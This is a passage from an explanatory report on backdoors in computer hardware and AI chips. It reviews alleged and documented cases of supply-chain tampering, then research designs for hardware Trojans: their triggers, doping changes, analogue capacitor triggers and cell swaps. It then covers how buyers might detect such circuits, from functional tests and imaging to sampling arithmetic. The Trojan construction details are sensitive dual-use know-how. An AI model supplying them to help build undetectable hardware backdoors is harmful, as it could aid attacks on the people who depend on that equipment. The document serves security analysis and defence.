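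Nobody has made public one of the allegedly altered boards, a photograph of a real implant or a recording of its traffic. That is a strong reason to doubt this accusation, because an extra component on a motherboard is much easier to find than a change inside a chip. An engineer can compare the board with its layout drawings or X-ray it. If Bloomberg was right, dozens of companies had such boards, and thousands of engineers have had a reason to look since 2018. Even sceptics such as the researcher Nicholas Weaver accept that the attack is technically possible, but the report that it happened is probably wrong, at least about the chips.

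The more recent case of Chinese solar equipment is harder to judge. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that American experts had taken apart inverters and batteries and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that were not listed in the product documents. An inverter connects solar panels to the electricity grid. Someone with access to undocumented radios in many inverters might bypass a utility's firewall and switch off all those inverters at once. The sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined.

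Some official support came in August 2025, when the US Federal Highway Administration warned that undocumented cellular radios had turned up in foreign-made inverters and battery systems, and advised road agencies to scan their solar-powered equipment. But the warning did not establish what the radios were for. Manufacturers commonly install such parts to monitor and update equipment remotely, and sometimes leave them out of the manual. The US Department of Energy had acknowledged in May that undisclosed functions might have no malicious purpose. It is plausible that the undocumented radios exist, but their use as backdoors remains unproven, since no public analysis appears to show one that accepted hidden commands or sent data it should not have.

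Intelligence files contain further accusations that outsiders cannot check. According to The Intercept, an internal American wiki attributed malicious startup firmware to China's military and listed products of two firmware makers, American Megatrends and Phoenix, as "compromised". The word could mean that China had tampered with the products, or only that American analysts knew of flaws in them. The same wiki recorded a claim, from one source with indirect access, that France's foreign intelligence service supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004.

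### Findings that experts read differently

In the best-known report of a backdoor in a chip's own circuitry, Skorobogatov and Woods examined the ProASIC3 and other Actel (later Microsemi) chips in 2012. By sending commands through the ProASIC3's test connection and measuring tiny changes in its power use, they found undocumented commands and extracted the secret key that unlocked them. They wrote that an attacker with the key could read or change the design a customer had loaded into the chip, or permanently damage the chip. The function was in the silicon, so no software update could remove it.

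The evidence did not support early press reports that this was a Chinese backdoor in an American military chip. The commands were part of Actel's design, and Skorobogatov and Woods found traces of them in the company's development software, which a foundry would have had no reason to alter. Microsemi denied designing any feature to get around a customer's security. It said there was an internal test facility, which was disabled in the chips it shipped. Both sides agree that the designer put the function there but disagree about what it was for and how well it was protected. No one has produced evidence that a government asked for it.

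British inspectors had far better access to Huawei's products than most buyers get. From 2010 Huawei paid for an evaluation centre near Oxford, where staff with British security clearance studied its equipment and source code. An oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre reported on the work every year. In March 2019 the board described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. One product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, some old enough to have well-known flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

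That judgment covered only the cause of the defects the inspectors found, though it is sometimes quoted as if it had cleared Huawei. The same report explains that the inspectors could not rule out other defects because they could not generally confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was too disorderly. Poor engineering also gives an attacker many accidental flaws to use, which makes a deliberate backdoor less necessary.

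A case from 2025 was settled more quickly. At a conference in Madrid in March, two researchers from the Spanish company Tarlogic presented 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip from the Shanghai company Espressif that is built into more than a billion devices. The commands could read and change the chip's memory and make it impersonate another device. Tarlogic first called them a backdoor, and news reports repeated the word. Other specialists pointed out that the commands worked only for software already running on the device and that nobody could send them over Bluetooth, so they did not let an outsider in. Within days of its announcement, Tarlogic changed its description to a "hidden feature". Espressif said the commands were for internal testing and promised an update that would restrict them.

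### Where the tampering took place

Six cases are documented, counting the NSA's catalogue as one. In two, Crypto AG and the pagers, the attacker controlled the company that made or sold the equipment. In two more, the Syrian order and the equipment for classified phone calls, the NSA opened a shipment. The Juniper firewalls and most of the catalogue's implants involved altered firmware. The groups overlap a little because the NSA could also install some of its firmware on intercepted machines.

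None of the six cases involved a circuit that a foundry had altered without the designer's knowledge. Neither did any of the accusations and disputed findings above, since Bloomberg described an extra part on a board and the ProASIC3 commands came from the designer. Crypto's H-460 comes closest to a malicious circuit, but its weakness was in the design, so the factory only had to build what it received. The historical record gives more reason to worry about designers, firmware and deliveries than about the dishonest manufacturer that research on tampering often assumes.

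China's concern about American-designed AI chips has a close precedent, because American intelligence has secretly designed equipment for export and tampered with deliveries. There is no public precedent of the same kind for the American concern about Chinese foundries. But an American verifier who had to rely on Chinese-designed AI chips would still face the same problem as Crypto's customers.

### The reply that successful backdoors stay secret

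People who fear foundries can argue that a successful backdoor never enters the public record, and the way the documented cases came to light supports this. Four became public through leaks, and the tampering with the pagers became known when they exploded. Only Juniper's case came to light through inspection, when the company examined its own code. An examination by army engineers who already suspected Crypto's weakness failed to expose it. In a secret 2009 report quoted by The Intercept, American intelligence agencies admitted that they lacked the access and technology for "reliable detection of such operations", so even they could not say how common tampering was.

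Some evidence suggests that other cases remain hidden. In 2007, Swiss officials gave the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary delegation that oversees intelligence, a fact sheet stating that many makers of encryption devices built in weaknesses for certain customers, and that the United States and some allies were behind the practice. It named no companies. In 2013, the New York Times reported that the NSA had found ways into some encryption chips, either by getting chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting flaws, but the newspaper could not say which. If chipmakers did cooperate, states have already put backdoors into commercial chips, and the public does not know which chips.

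But the documents Snowden leaked partly correct for this bias, because they describe operations that were working well and that the victims had not noticed. They contain plenty about interception and firmware but no confirmed example of a circuit altered at a foundry. This is modest evidence that the method was rare, at least for the NSA up to 2013. It is weaker evidence about other agencies or later years. An operation inside a foundry would also be among an agency's most closely guarded secrets, so it might not appear in the documents.

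The risk to the attacker is another reason to expect few such operations. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that an attack during design or manufacture is very risky and that attackers usually have safer options. An altered chip may go to thousands of customers, any of whom might find the change, whereas an intercepted shipment goes to one. Most organisations also have ordinary software flaws that an intruder can use instead.

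This reasoning is less reassuring for AI data centres than for ordinary offices. The NSA used supply-chain operations for "isolated or complex networks", according to a 2007 presentation, and a well-guarded AI cluster may be both. A state that wanted to spy on one, or to falsify what its chips report, might be unable to use cheaper methods. The number of customers also matters less if a foundry makes a particular AI chip mainly for a few very large buyers.

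Secrecy can explain why there is no public case of a foundry Trojan, but it is not evidence that one exists, because the same explanation would fit any chip from any country. The record shows that at least two states, the United States and West Germany, sold rigged equipment to other governments for more than twenty years, and that the United States later altered equipment in transit. How often China does the same cannot be determined from the record, because no comparable collection of files from a Chinese intelligence agency has become public.

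## How a hidden function is built into a chip

Researchers have published working designs for malicious circuits since about 2008, and one team had its design manufactured. Their work shows that hidden functions are technically possible and why a chip's ordinary tests would probably miss them. No confirmed case of a circuit altered at a foundry has become public.

### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan that was always active would soon be detected. Most Trojans therefore have a trigger, which monitors signals inside the chip and keeps the payload (the hidden function) switched off until a rare condition occurs. The condition might be a particular value, a sequence of events, the passage of time or a temperature.

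A trigger can be designed to respond to only one 64-bit value, a specific string of 64 ones and zeros. There are 2⁶⁴ such strings, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a tester who tries a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. Testing a thousand identical chips at once would cut this to about seven months, but the attacker can easily make the search longer. A circuit that recognises an 80-bit value is only about a quarter larger, and the search takes 65,536 times as long.

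This calculation understates the difficulty, because it assumes the tester knows how long the value is and where to enter it. The trigger might also depend on what the chip has stored. A modest processor with 80 kilobytes of fast internal memory has at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² possible internal states, according to *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008). A tester who set off the trigger by luck would also have to notice the effect. If the payload only gave a program extra privileges, most software would run exactly as before.

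A more elaborate trigger is less likely to go off by accident, but it needs more circuitry, which gives an inspector more to find. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) explain in *A2* that an attacker has to balance these two risks. The best-known demonstrations do this in different ways and at different stages of manufacture.

### Editing the design

King and colleagues made two malicious versions of the Leon3, an open-source processor with about 1.79 million logic gates, by editing its source description at the design stage.

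One version added 959 gates to the processor, an increase of 0.05 per cent. The processor stopped keeping ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory when a program passed a secret sequence of bytes through it. The researchers wrote a program that used this to gain root access, which is full control of the machine.

The other version added 1,341 gates, or 0.08 per cent, and let the processor run code that the operating system could not see. To activate it, the attacker sent the machine an unrequested network packet. An operating system has to examine such a packet before discarding it, which gave the altered processor time to recognise the trigger and load the hidden code from the packet. The code then made the login program accept the attacker's chosen password for any account. With different hidden code, the same circuitry collected users' passwords and sent them out by overwriting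 outgoing packets.

An earlier malicious circuit from IBM used 406 gates and could leak only one kind of encryption key. King and colleagues used roughly two to three times as many gates, but their design could do far more because the circuit only gave the attacker a way in, and the attacker supplied the rest as software. An attacker using this approach can decide what the backdoor is for after the chip is made.

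The hidden code used some of the processor's fast memory, so it slowed other programs. An attack that switched the code on briefly and then removed it slowed them by 1.34 per cent on average, compared with 1.32 per cent when an intruder logged in with the real password. Leaving the code on all the time slowed them by 13 per cent, which an attentive owner might notice. King and colleagues ran the altered processor on a programmable chip and tested the password theft only in a simulator, so they did not show that the changes would survive commercial manufacture.

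### Changing the doping

A foundry usually receives a finished layout, which makes it hard to add hundreds of gates and connect them. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) looked for a change that needed no extra circuitry. Transistors depend on doping, the addition of impurities that determine whether a region of silicon conducts through negative or positive charges. A manufacturer can fix a gate's output permanently at one or zero by using the wrong type of impurity in parts of a few transistors. The wiring and the outlines of the transistors stay the same.

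Becker and colleagues applied the idea to a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, and this generator produces 128-bit numbers, so an outsider should have to guess among 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The altered version fixed most of the generator's internal values at constants known only to the attacker and let only n bits vary, with n chosen by the attacker. The output was still 128 bits long but had only 2ⁿ possible values. With n set to 32, an attacker trying a billion candidates a second would find the right one in less than five seconds.

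The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test, which runs at each start-up. The test feeds in a known input and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. The attacker can search in simulation for constants that happen to produce the correct checksum, which Becker and colleagues estimated would take about two billion tries. Intel had left out the usual test connections because they might have exposed the generator's secrets, so the self-test was the only functional test the generator had to pass.

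With n at 32, the output also passed every test in the random-number test suite from NIST, the US standards agency. These tests look for statistical patterns. The generator's last step is a strong cipher whose output looks random even when its inputs differ by only a few bits.

This Trojan has no trigger, because the weakness is always present. It also doesn't need to send anything to the attacker, who only has to intercept messages encrypted with the weak keys. The NSA was in much the same position with Crypto AG's rigged machines. In a second design, Becker and colleagues altered two gates so that their power use revealed an encryption key, but the attacker would have to measure the chip's power consumption to get it.

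Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations and did not report making a chip. They also claimed that inspectors could not see the altered doping under a microscope. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) disproved this by using electron-microscope and ion-beam imaging to make the doping types visible in a chip built on the same principle. The attack on the random numbers does not depend on that claim, but an attacker could no longer count on escaping a sufficiently thorough inspection.

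### Adding an analogue circuit at the foundry

An attacker who changes only the doping can use only the circuits already there, which makes a sophisticated trigger difficult to build. Yang and colleagues therefore added a circuit, but kept it tiny by making it analogue. Instead of the many logic gates a digital trigger uses to count events, theirs used a capacitor, which stores charge. Each time a chosen wire in the processor switched, a little charge flowed into the capacitor, and between switches some leaked away, so only rapid, repeated switching could fill it. When the capacitor was full, the payload changed the one bit that recorded whether the running program had the operating system's privileges.

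The chosen wire signalled a division by zero. Ordinary programs have no reason to divide by zero repeatedly, but anyone who can run a program on the machine can write one that does. At the highest switching rate tested, one version of the trigger fired after about seven switches on average and another after about 13. If the switching stopped, the trigger reset within microseconds, so occasional errors in normal software did not accumulate.

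The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about the size of a standard cell, one of the ready-made blocks engineers use to build digital chips. The attack circuitry took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area. A digital counter built to do the same job needed 91 cells.

Yang and colleagues altered an open-source processor, the OR1200, and had it manufactured with 65-nanometre technology. (The number labels a generation of the manufacturing process, and lower numbers mean smaller transistors.) The attack succeeded on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. None of the five benchmark programs they ran triggered the attack. Five programs are a small sample of what a customer might run, but they came from different kinds of application.

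This is the strongest of the demonstrations because it worked in real silicon, but the attack would be harder for a dishonest foundry than it was for the researchers. The researchers had chosen the processor and produced the layout themselves, so they already knew what each wire did. A foundry would have to reconstruct a netlist from the layout and then simulate the chip to find suitable wires. Yang and colleagues did locate the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names, which suggests that the task is feasible, at least for a small processor with a public specification.

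### What the attacker needs

Each attack requires access to the chip during production, some knowledge of its design, a way to activate the hidden function and a way to get data out.

| Demonstration | Access | Knowledge of the design | Activation | Way to get data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | The processor's source description | The full source | A network packet, or a program on the machine | The network |
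| Becker and colleagues, random numbers | Control over doping during manufacture | Where the generator keeps its internal values, and how the self-test works | None | Interception of messages encrypted with weak keys |
| Yang and colleagues | The layout, before or during manufacture | Which wires rarely switch, and where the privilege bit is | A program without special rights | Any channel open to a program with full control |

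The last two columns matter most for a machine that is cut off from outside signals. The network packet could not reach such a machine, and stolen passwords could not leave it over the network. But the machine still takes in data by other routes, and King and colleagues suggest that a trigger could arrive in the first block of a USB stick. An owner who wants to deceive a verifier, and whose chips come from its own country, could also activate a hidden function through the jobs it runs every day.

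Isolation does not stop a hidden function that acts on its own. A timer can trigger it without a message from outside, and a payload that breaks the chip or falsifies its results does not need to send data. King and colleagues mention a circuit that fails after two years of operation as an example of a simple attack.

### Cost and risk compared with firmware

A state that wants a hidden function in a server can probably get one more cheaply through firmware than by altering a chip. King and colleagues call altering a chip expensive, though they give no price, and expect only well-resourced attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, to attempt it. An attacker who alters a chip has to do so before production, when it may not be clear where the chips will go, and cannot correct a mistake afterwards. With firmware, the attacker can wait until the target has ordered the equipment,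 as the NSA did.

An altered chip is also more likely to be discovered than altered firmware, because many customers may receive the chip and the attacker can't delete the circuit afterwards. An attacker can confine altered firmware to one machine and may be able to erase it later.

A chip's owner can't remove a malicious circuit, which makes it attractive to an attacker. Reinstalling clean firmware doesn't change the circuitry, and no software can reliably check the hardware it runs on. A state could decide that such a circuit was worth the extra expense against a target that often reinstalls and verifies its firmware, as a well-run AI data centre might.

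Firmware tampering is a documented practice, but the circuit-level attacks described here are publicly known only from research. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated one that went through the commercial production of a large chip and reached an unsuspecting customer.

### Larger chips and newer processes

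The processors in these experiments are small compared with a modern AI chip. In some ways a bigger chip makes the attacker's job easier. In a processor with a billion gates, the 1,341 gates that King and colleagues added would be about one gate in 750,000. Yang and colleagues expected their attack to be easier to build and harder to detect in a mainstream Intel or AMD processor, which has many more wires to choose from. They did not test this. But they noted that such processors have several units that can do the same calculation, so the attacker's program might run on a unit that the trigger is not connected to.

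Research since 2025 has dealt more directly with scale. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes software that reads a netlist with up to millions of connections, finds regions that rarely become active, and inserts trigger and payload patterns there. The machine-learning detectors the researchers tried failed to find the insertions. However, the researchers wanted safe material for testing detectors, so they designed the patterns to leave the chip's visible behaviour unchanged. The result shows that software can find suitable hiding places in a large design, but not that an attacker could use them to build a useful backdoor.

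Other recent work examines Trojans hidden inside standard cells. The netlist does not show what is inside each cell, so designers generally trust the supplier to provide the correct contents. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) considers a dishonest library vendor or foundry that alters selected cells. Tools that search the netlist for suspicious gates would miss such a Trojan because it is inside a cell the designer meant to use.

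*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler method, swapping one legitimate cell for another. The researchers studied electron-microscope images of four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology. In every chip they found pairs of cells that did different things but looked the same, or almost the same. Most pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. The researchers swapped such cells in Ibex, a small open-source processor, to build a backdoor that gives a program privileges it should not have.

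According to Dorschel and colleagues, one person with access to the design files could make the substitution, either at the foundry or by intercepting the files on their way there. The foundry's normal process would then turn the altered layout into chips, so nobody else would have to cooperate. The person would need to know the design well enough to choose the right cells.

Lookalike pairs of cells were markedly more common in the 28-nanometre chip than in the other three. This is worrying because current AI chips use much finer processes, but the comparison covers only one cell library at each size, which is too few to establish that the trend continues. More expensive imaging might also distinguish some of the pairs. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers identify the lookalike cells in a library and avoid them, which they expect would make a chip only slightly larger or slower.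 This precaution protects an honest designer from a dishonest foundry but doesn't help a buyer who distrusts the designer.

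## Whether a buyer can find a hidden function

A buyer looking for a hidden function has to compare the chip with something, such as a list of correct answers, a design file or another chip. The comparison fails if the difference is too small or too rare to notice, or if whatever the buyer compares the chip with also contains the hidden function.

### Testing a working chip

In functional testing, an engineer gives the chip inputs and compares its outputs with those the design should produce. This is cheap because manufacturers already do it to find production faults. It can catch a hidden function that is always active and visibly changes what the chip does, such as the backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed for the Ibex processor by swapping only three cells in a 65-nanometre version and two in a 28-nanometre version. The backdoor has no trigger, so the processor always gives every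 program full privileges, and a test program that tried to read protected memory would wrongly succeed.

Functional testing does much worse against a trigger that activates only on one 64-bit value, or against Becker and colleagues' weakened random-number generator, whose output looked normal. Testers can improve their chances by choosing inputs that cause rare events inside the chip, an approach that *COVERT* (2026) applies to off-the-shelf processors. But a tester who finds nothing doesn't know how many rare events the tests failed to cause.

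A buyer can also measure a chip's power use or timing, since extra circuitry draws some power and can delay signals even while its payload is switched off. *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal et al., 2007) proposes recording the power use of a few chips from a batch as they process the same inputs, then taking those chips apart to confirm that they contain no extra circuitry. The buyer can then use their measurements as a fingerprint to check the rest of the batch without damaging any more chips.

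Small manufacturing variations change how much power each chip uses, and a Trojan whose effect is smaller than these variations is hard to detect. Adding the 1,341 gates of King and colleagues' larger design to a billion-gate chip that draws 700 watts would raise its power use by about a thousandth of a watt, if every gate used the same amount. Measuring one region of the chip at a time makes the effect easier to see, but swapping a cell for a similar one may change power use even less than adding gates. Dorschel and colleagues recommend electrical tests as a routine, inexpensive check, but not as a substitute for physical inspection.

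### Proving properties of a design

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a particular property, for example that no ordinary program can change the bit that records its privileges. An engineer writes the property down precisely and uses software to check the design against it. Because the proof covers every possible input, it rules out violations with even the rarest triggers, which testing could easily miss.

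The proof applies only to the properties the engineer thought of and the version of the design they had. A circuit that leaks an encryption key through its power use would not violate a rule about privileges. A foundry can also alter the chip after the proof is done. The proof would miss Yang and colleagues' analogue trigger for this reason, and because these proofs normally treat signals as ones and zeros and ignore charge building up in a capacitor.

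Baker and colleagues say formal verification is labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, although they think progress in AI could reduce the cost. They suggest using it on narrow designs, which might include a chip's security module. The buyer also needs access to the design, which companies usually keep secret.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

An inspector can also look at the circuits directly, which usually destroys the chip. Technicians remove the packaging with acid or a milling machine, strip away the layers one by one, and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins the images into a map, identifies the wires and transistors, and works out which logic gates they form. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, explains how errors enter at each stage. Dust can hide part of a circuit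 and uneven etching can destroy part of a layer, so a perfect result requires several copies of the same chip.

The work is easier for an inspector who has the layout, because the software only has to check that each cell looks as it should. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research and foundries had made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so Moos, acting as the red team, altered the design files.

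He made ten changes to each file at random positions. In four places, the altered file showed an unused filler cell where the real chip had a logic cell, so the chip appeared to contain an added logic cell. In the other six, the file listed a different logic cell from the one on the chip.

The blue team did not know where the changes were. They milled and etched the silicon off the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. Imaging an area of one or two square millimetres took 23 to 53 hours, and the software then ran for two to five hours. The software looked for additions by searching the filler areas for vias, the small vertical connections that link a logic cell to the wiring above. It looked for replacements by comparing each cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

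| Process | Cells in the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

In total, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. A person can check a few hundred suspicious cells by eye, so the false alarms are only a nuisance. The three missed changes are more worrying because they were all on the chip with the smallest features. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* suggests that a clean room, a specialised microscope and better software would improve the results.

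Dorschel and colleagues later tried a new program on the same images. It compares the positions of the vias in each cell, and it found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original software had missed. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. On the 65-nanometre chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the program misidentified bright specks in the images as vias.

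Both sets of results concern changes at random positions, and a capable attacker would choose more carefully. Among the lookalike cells Dorschel and colleagues identified, five pairs in the 28-nanometre chip and one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had identical via patterns. When the researchers tested swaps within these pairs, even their improved program could not reliably tell the cells apart. The finding that 37 of 40 changes were detectable is therefore weak evidence of how many an expert attacker could hide.

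A designer can avoid these cells with almost no increase in chip area. When Dorschel and colleagues removed all nine affected cell types from a 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013 per cent.

Puschner and colleagues photographed only the chip's lowest layer, so they would have missed a change confined to the wiring above it. Ordinary images also do not show doping, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that it would be expensive and difficult to get uniformly good images of doping across an entire chip.

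### The gap between tested chips and AI chips

The 28-nanometre generation dates from about 2010. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses a process from its foundry's 5-nanometre family. Its transistors also have raised fins instead of a flat surface. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on reverse engineering chips with fin transistors, and none on the next transistor design, which entered production around 2022. They warn that current generations of chips cannot be properly verified.

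The review by Karadağ and colleagues covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it does not show what intelligence agencies can do in secret. Sample preparation and imaging equipment can cost millions of dollars, and they say these methods are used mainly in national security and supply-chain work. Some governments are probably ahead of the published research, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

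Chip size is also a problem. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip, and an H100 measures about 814 square millimetres. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the lowest layer of an H100. If false alarms were as common per square millimetre, someone would have to check about 300,000 cells. A state could buy faster microscopes and run many at once, but the H100's smaller features would require sharper images, which take longer.

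Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work by photographing a different layer on each of several copies of the chip, or by using microscopes with many electron beams. An inspector could also scan only the most important part, such as the security module, which is much quicker but cannot reveal a Trojan elsewhere on the chip.

X-rays might eventually let inspectors see inside a chip without destroying it. *LamNI* describes earlier work in which researchers imaged a block about 50 micrometres wide from a 16-nanometre circuit, in three dimensions and with an estimated resolution of 18.9 nanometres. A team at a Swiss laboratory has since reached 4 nanometres, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The previous limit of about 15 nanometres was too coarse for the transistors in modern chips, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest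 microchips*.

The Swiss researchers still had to cut up a commercial chip to get their sample, a fragment less than 5 micrometres across. Covering an H100 would take more than 40 million fragments of that width. Sharper images also need far more X-rays. According to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number needed for a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, so seeing details half as large takes 16 times as many. Most published work at this scale has used synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays.

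The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded several attempts to improve inspection. In its *TRUST* programme, DARPA judged methods by how often they detected a change and how often they wrongly rejected a good chip. Any change counted, malicious or not, so the researchers did not have to guess what a Trojan would look like. Each year they had to examine more transistors in less time. Another DARPA project, Expose, developed three-dimensional X-ray inspection, and USC Information Sciences Institute calls it the first of its kind. The publicly documented DARPA programmes are mostly older, and neither they nor the academic work of 2025 and 2026 appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete inspection of a current AI chip.

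### The need for a trusted reference

The buyer needs a reference, either a design file or a sample chip, that is itself free of the hidden function, and faster microscopes would not provide one. Puschner and colleagues and Dorschel and colleagues all assumed that the original design was free of backdoors. If the designer put the backdoor in the original design, the chip will match its layout. For example, an inspector who checked Crypto AG's H-460 against the NSA's drawings would have found that the factory had built it correctly.

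Some buyers use a "golden" chip, which they believe is clean, as the reference. But they need another method to confirm that it is clean, and that usually requires the design file. Buyers can avoid this problem by comparing chips of the same model with one another. This can show that someone altered a few of them, perhaps during shipping, but it can't detect an alteration that every chip shares.

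Without a reference, the inspector would have to recover the whole netlist and work out what each part does. Researchers call a recovered netlist a "sea of gates", according to Karadağ and colleagues, because it is large and shows little of its structure. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. Even an analyst who found an undocumented command might not be able to tell whether it was a backdoor, as happened with the ProASIC3.

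Publishing a chip's design helps with part of this problem. Outside experts can search the design for backdoors and prove properties of it, and inspectors can compare the chip with it. But publication does not prove that the delivered chip matches the design, because a seller could publish one design and manufacture another. British inspectors faced the same difficulty with Huawei's source code.

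Checking that a chip matches its published design is laborious, because the published design is usually a source description and an inspector needs a layout to compare with the microscope images. A buyer could generate a layout by running the design software again, but Baker and colleagues warn that the software may give a different result each time and that running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The alternative is to work backwards from the images, but Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against a source description as an unsolved research problem.

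Chip companies would also object to revealing trade secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that greater confidence in a product's security could partly compensate them, and that hackers have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs. Even with a published design, the buyer has to image real chips to find out what the foundry made.

### How many chips to inspect

Destructive inspection shows only what was in the chips it destroyed, so the buyer has to judge the rest from a sample. Suppose a share f of the chips is altered, and the buyer picks n at random and inspects them perfectly. Each one has a probability of 1 − f of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about:

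1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1,000 chips out of 100,000 are altered, inspecting 300 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding one of them. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. With a million chips and the same share altered, 300 inspections would still give about the same chance.

If only 10 of the 100,000 are altered, the formula gives about 30,000 inspections for the same confidence. This is a little too high because the formula assumes the stock never shrinks, when each clean chip the buyer destroys makes the next pick slightly more likely to be an altered one. If the buyer inspects n of N chips and K are altered, the chance of missing them all is closer to (1 − n/N)ᴷ, which gives about 26,000 inspections. For a single altered chip, the buyer would have to destroy 95,000 of the 100,000.

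At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, 300 chips would cost $9 million and 26,000 would cost $780 million, before any laboratory work. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, they need about 600 chips instead of 300 to reach 95 per cent in the first example. If they can never see the alteration, no sample is large enough.

The buyer also has to choose the chips at random from those in use. A supplier who chose the sample could send clean chips, much as Crypto sold secure machines to some customers and rigged ones to others. In a dispute between rival states, both might want to help choose the sample.

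The number of chips an attacker has to alter depends partly on where the tampering happens. A foundry prints circuits using masks, which work like stencils, so a change to a mask appears in every chip made with it. Then f is 1, and one perfect inspection is enough to find the change. To confine the change to ten chips, the foundry would need at least one extra mask and a separate production run, which is expensive and harder to hide from its own staff. An attacker who intercepts a shipment can easily alter a single server. Sampling is therefore much better suited to catching a dishonest foundry than an implant added in transit.

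How well sampling works also depends on the attacker's purpose. Shutting down most of a data centre by disabling its AI chips would require a hidden function in most of those chips, and a small sample would almost certainly include one. Sampling would be similarly likely to catch an attacker who falsified the records of a large share of the chips. To steal data, an attacker may need only one altered device in the right place, such as a network card that handles an AI model's files. One altered chip might also be enough to leak a signing key. For these last two purposes, an attacker can alter so few devices that sampling is useless.

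### What a well-funded state can rule out

A state can check every circuit board and much of the firmware, not just a sample, which is useful because so much documented tampering involved altered firmware or intercepted shipments. Technicians can X-ray each board and compare it with its drawings or with other boards. They can also use separate equipment to read the firmware directly from its memory chip, so that the device cannot falsify the result, and compare the firmware with the manufacturer's copy. These checks should catch most additions made during shipping. They would not catch a backdoor that the manufacturer wrote into its own firmware, or code stored inside the processor where the equipment cannot read it.

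A state that trusts the designer can probably also rule out added cells, and most replaced ones, across a production run at 40 nanometres or larger. With improved software, the same seems true at 28 nanometres if the designer avoided lookalike cells. A foundry could still change the wiring or the doping, and those changes take more work to check. Public research does not support the same confidence about current AI chips, although secret laboratories may do better.

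Even an excellent laboratory cannot reliably rule out a hidden function in an advanced AI chip that a rival designed. The inspectors would have no trustworthy reference design to compare it with, and would have to understand billions of transistors well enough to recognise a disguised backdoor. Hidden functions are easier to rule out in chips that a country designs itself and has made abroad, because the designer can supply an honest reference and make the chip easier to inspect.

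Even if a state's laboratory reached a confident answer, another state would have little reason to believe it. An agency that found a backdoor might keep it secret in order to use it, and a government that wanted to justify a ban might exaggerate an ordinary flaw. If the US government had announced in 2008 that it had found a backdoor in a Huawei firewall, China could plausibly have replied that the NSA had put it there.

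Publishing the evidence would help, but it would also reveal what the laboratory can and cannot detect. Images alone do not prove which chip they came from, and destructive inspection leaves no intact chip for the other side to examine. If the tampering affected only that chip, nobody could repeat the finding.

Puschner and colleagues published their images, design data and software, so Dorschel and colleagues could test their conclusions. Such openness is rare in this field, and published materials do not always let others reproduce the results. Karadağ and colleagues examined all 30 sets of tools and data released with the papers they reviewed, and could reproduce the key results with only seven. To be persuaded, a rival government would probably want to take its own sample from the same stock and examine it in a laboratory it controls.

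## When a location check or remote shutdown counts as a backdoor

In July 2025 China's internet regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. Much of the regulator's case concerned functions that American politicians had proposed in public. Since a backdoor must be hidden, the dispute is a good test of whether a location check or remote shutdown counts as one.

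### The summons over the H20

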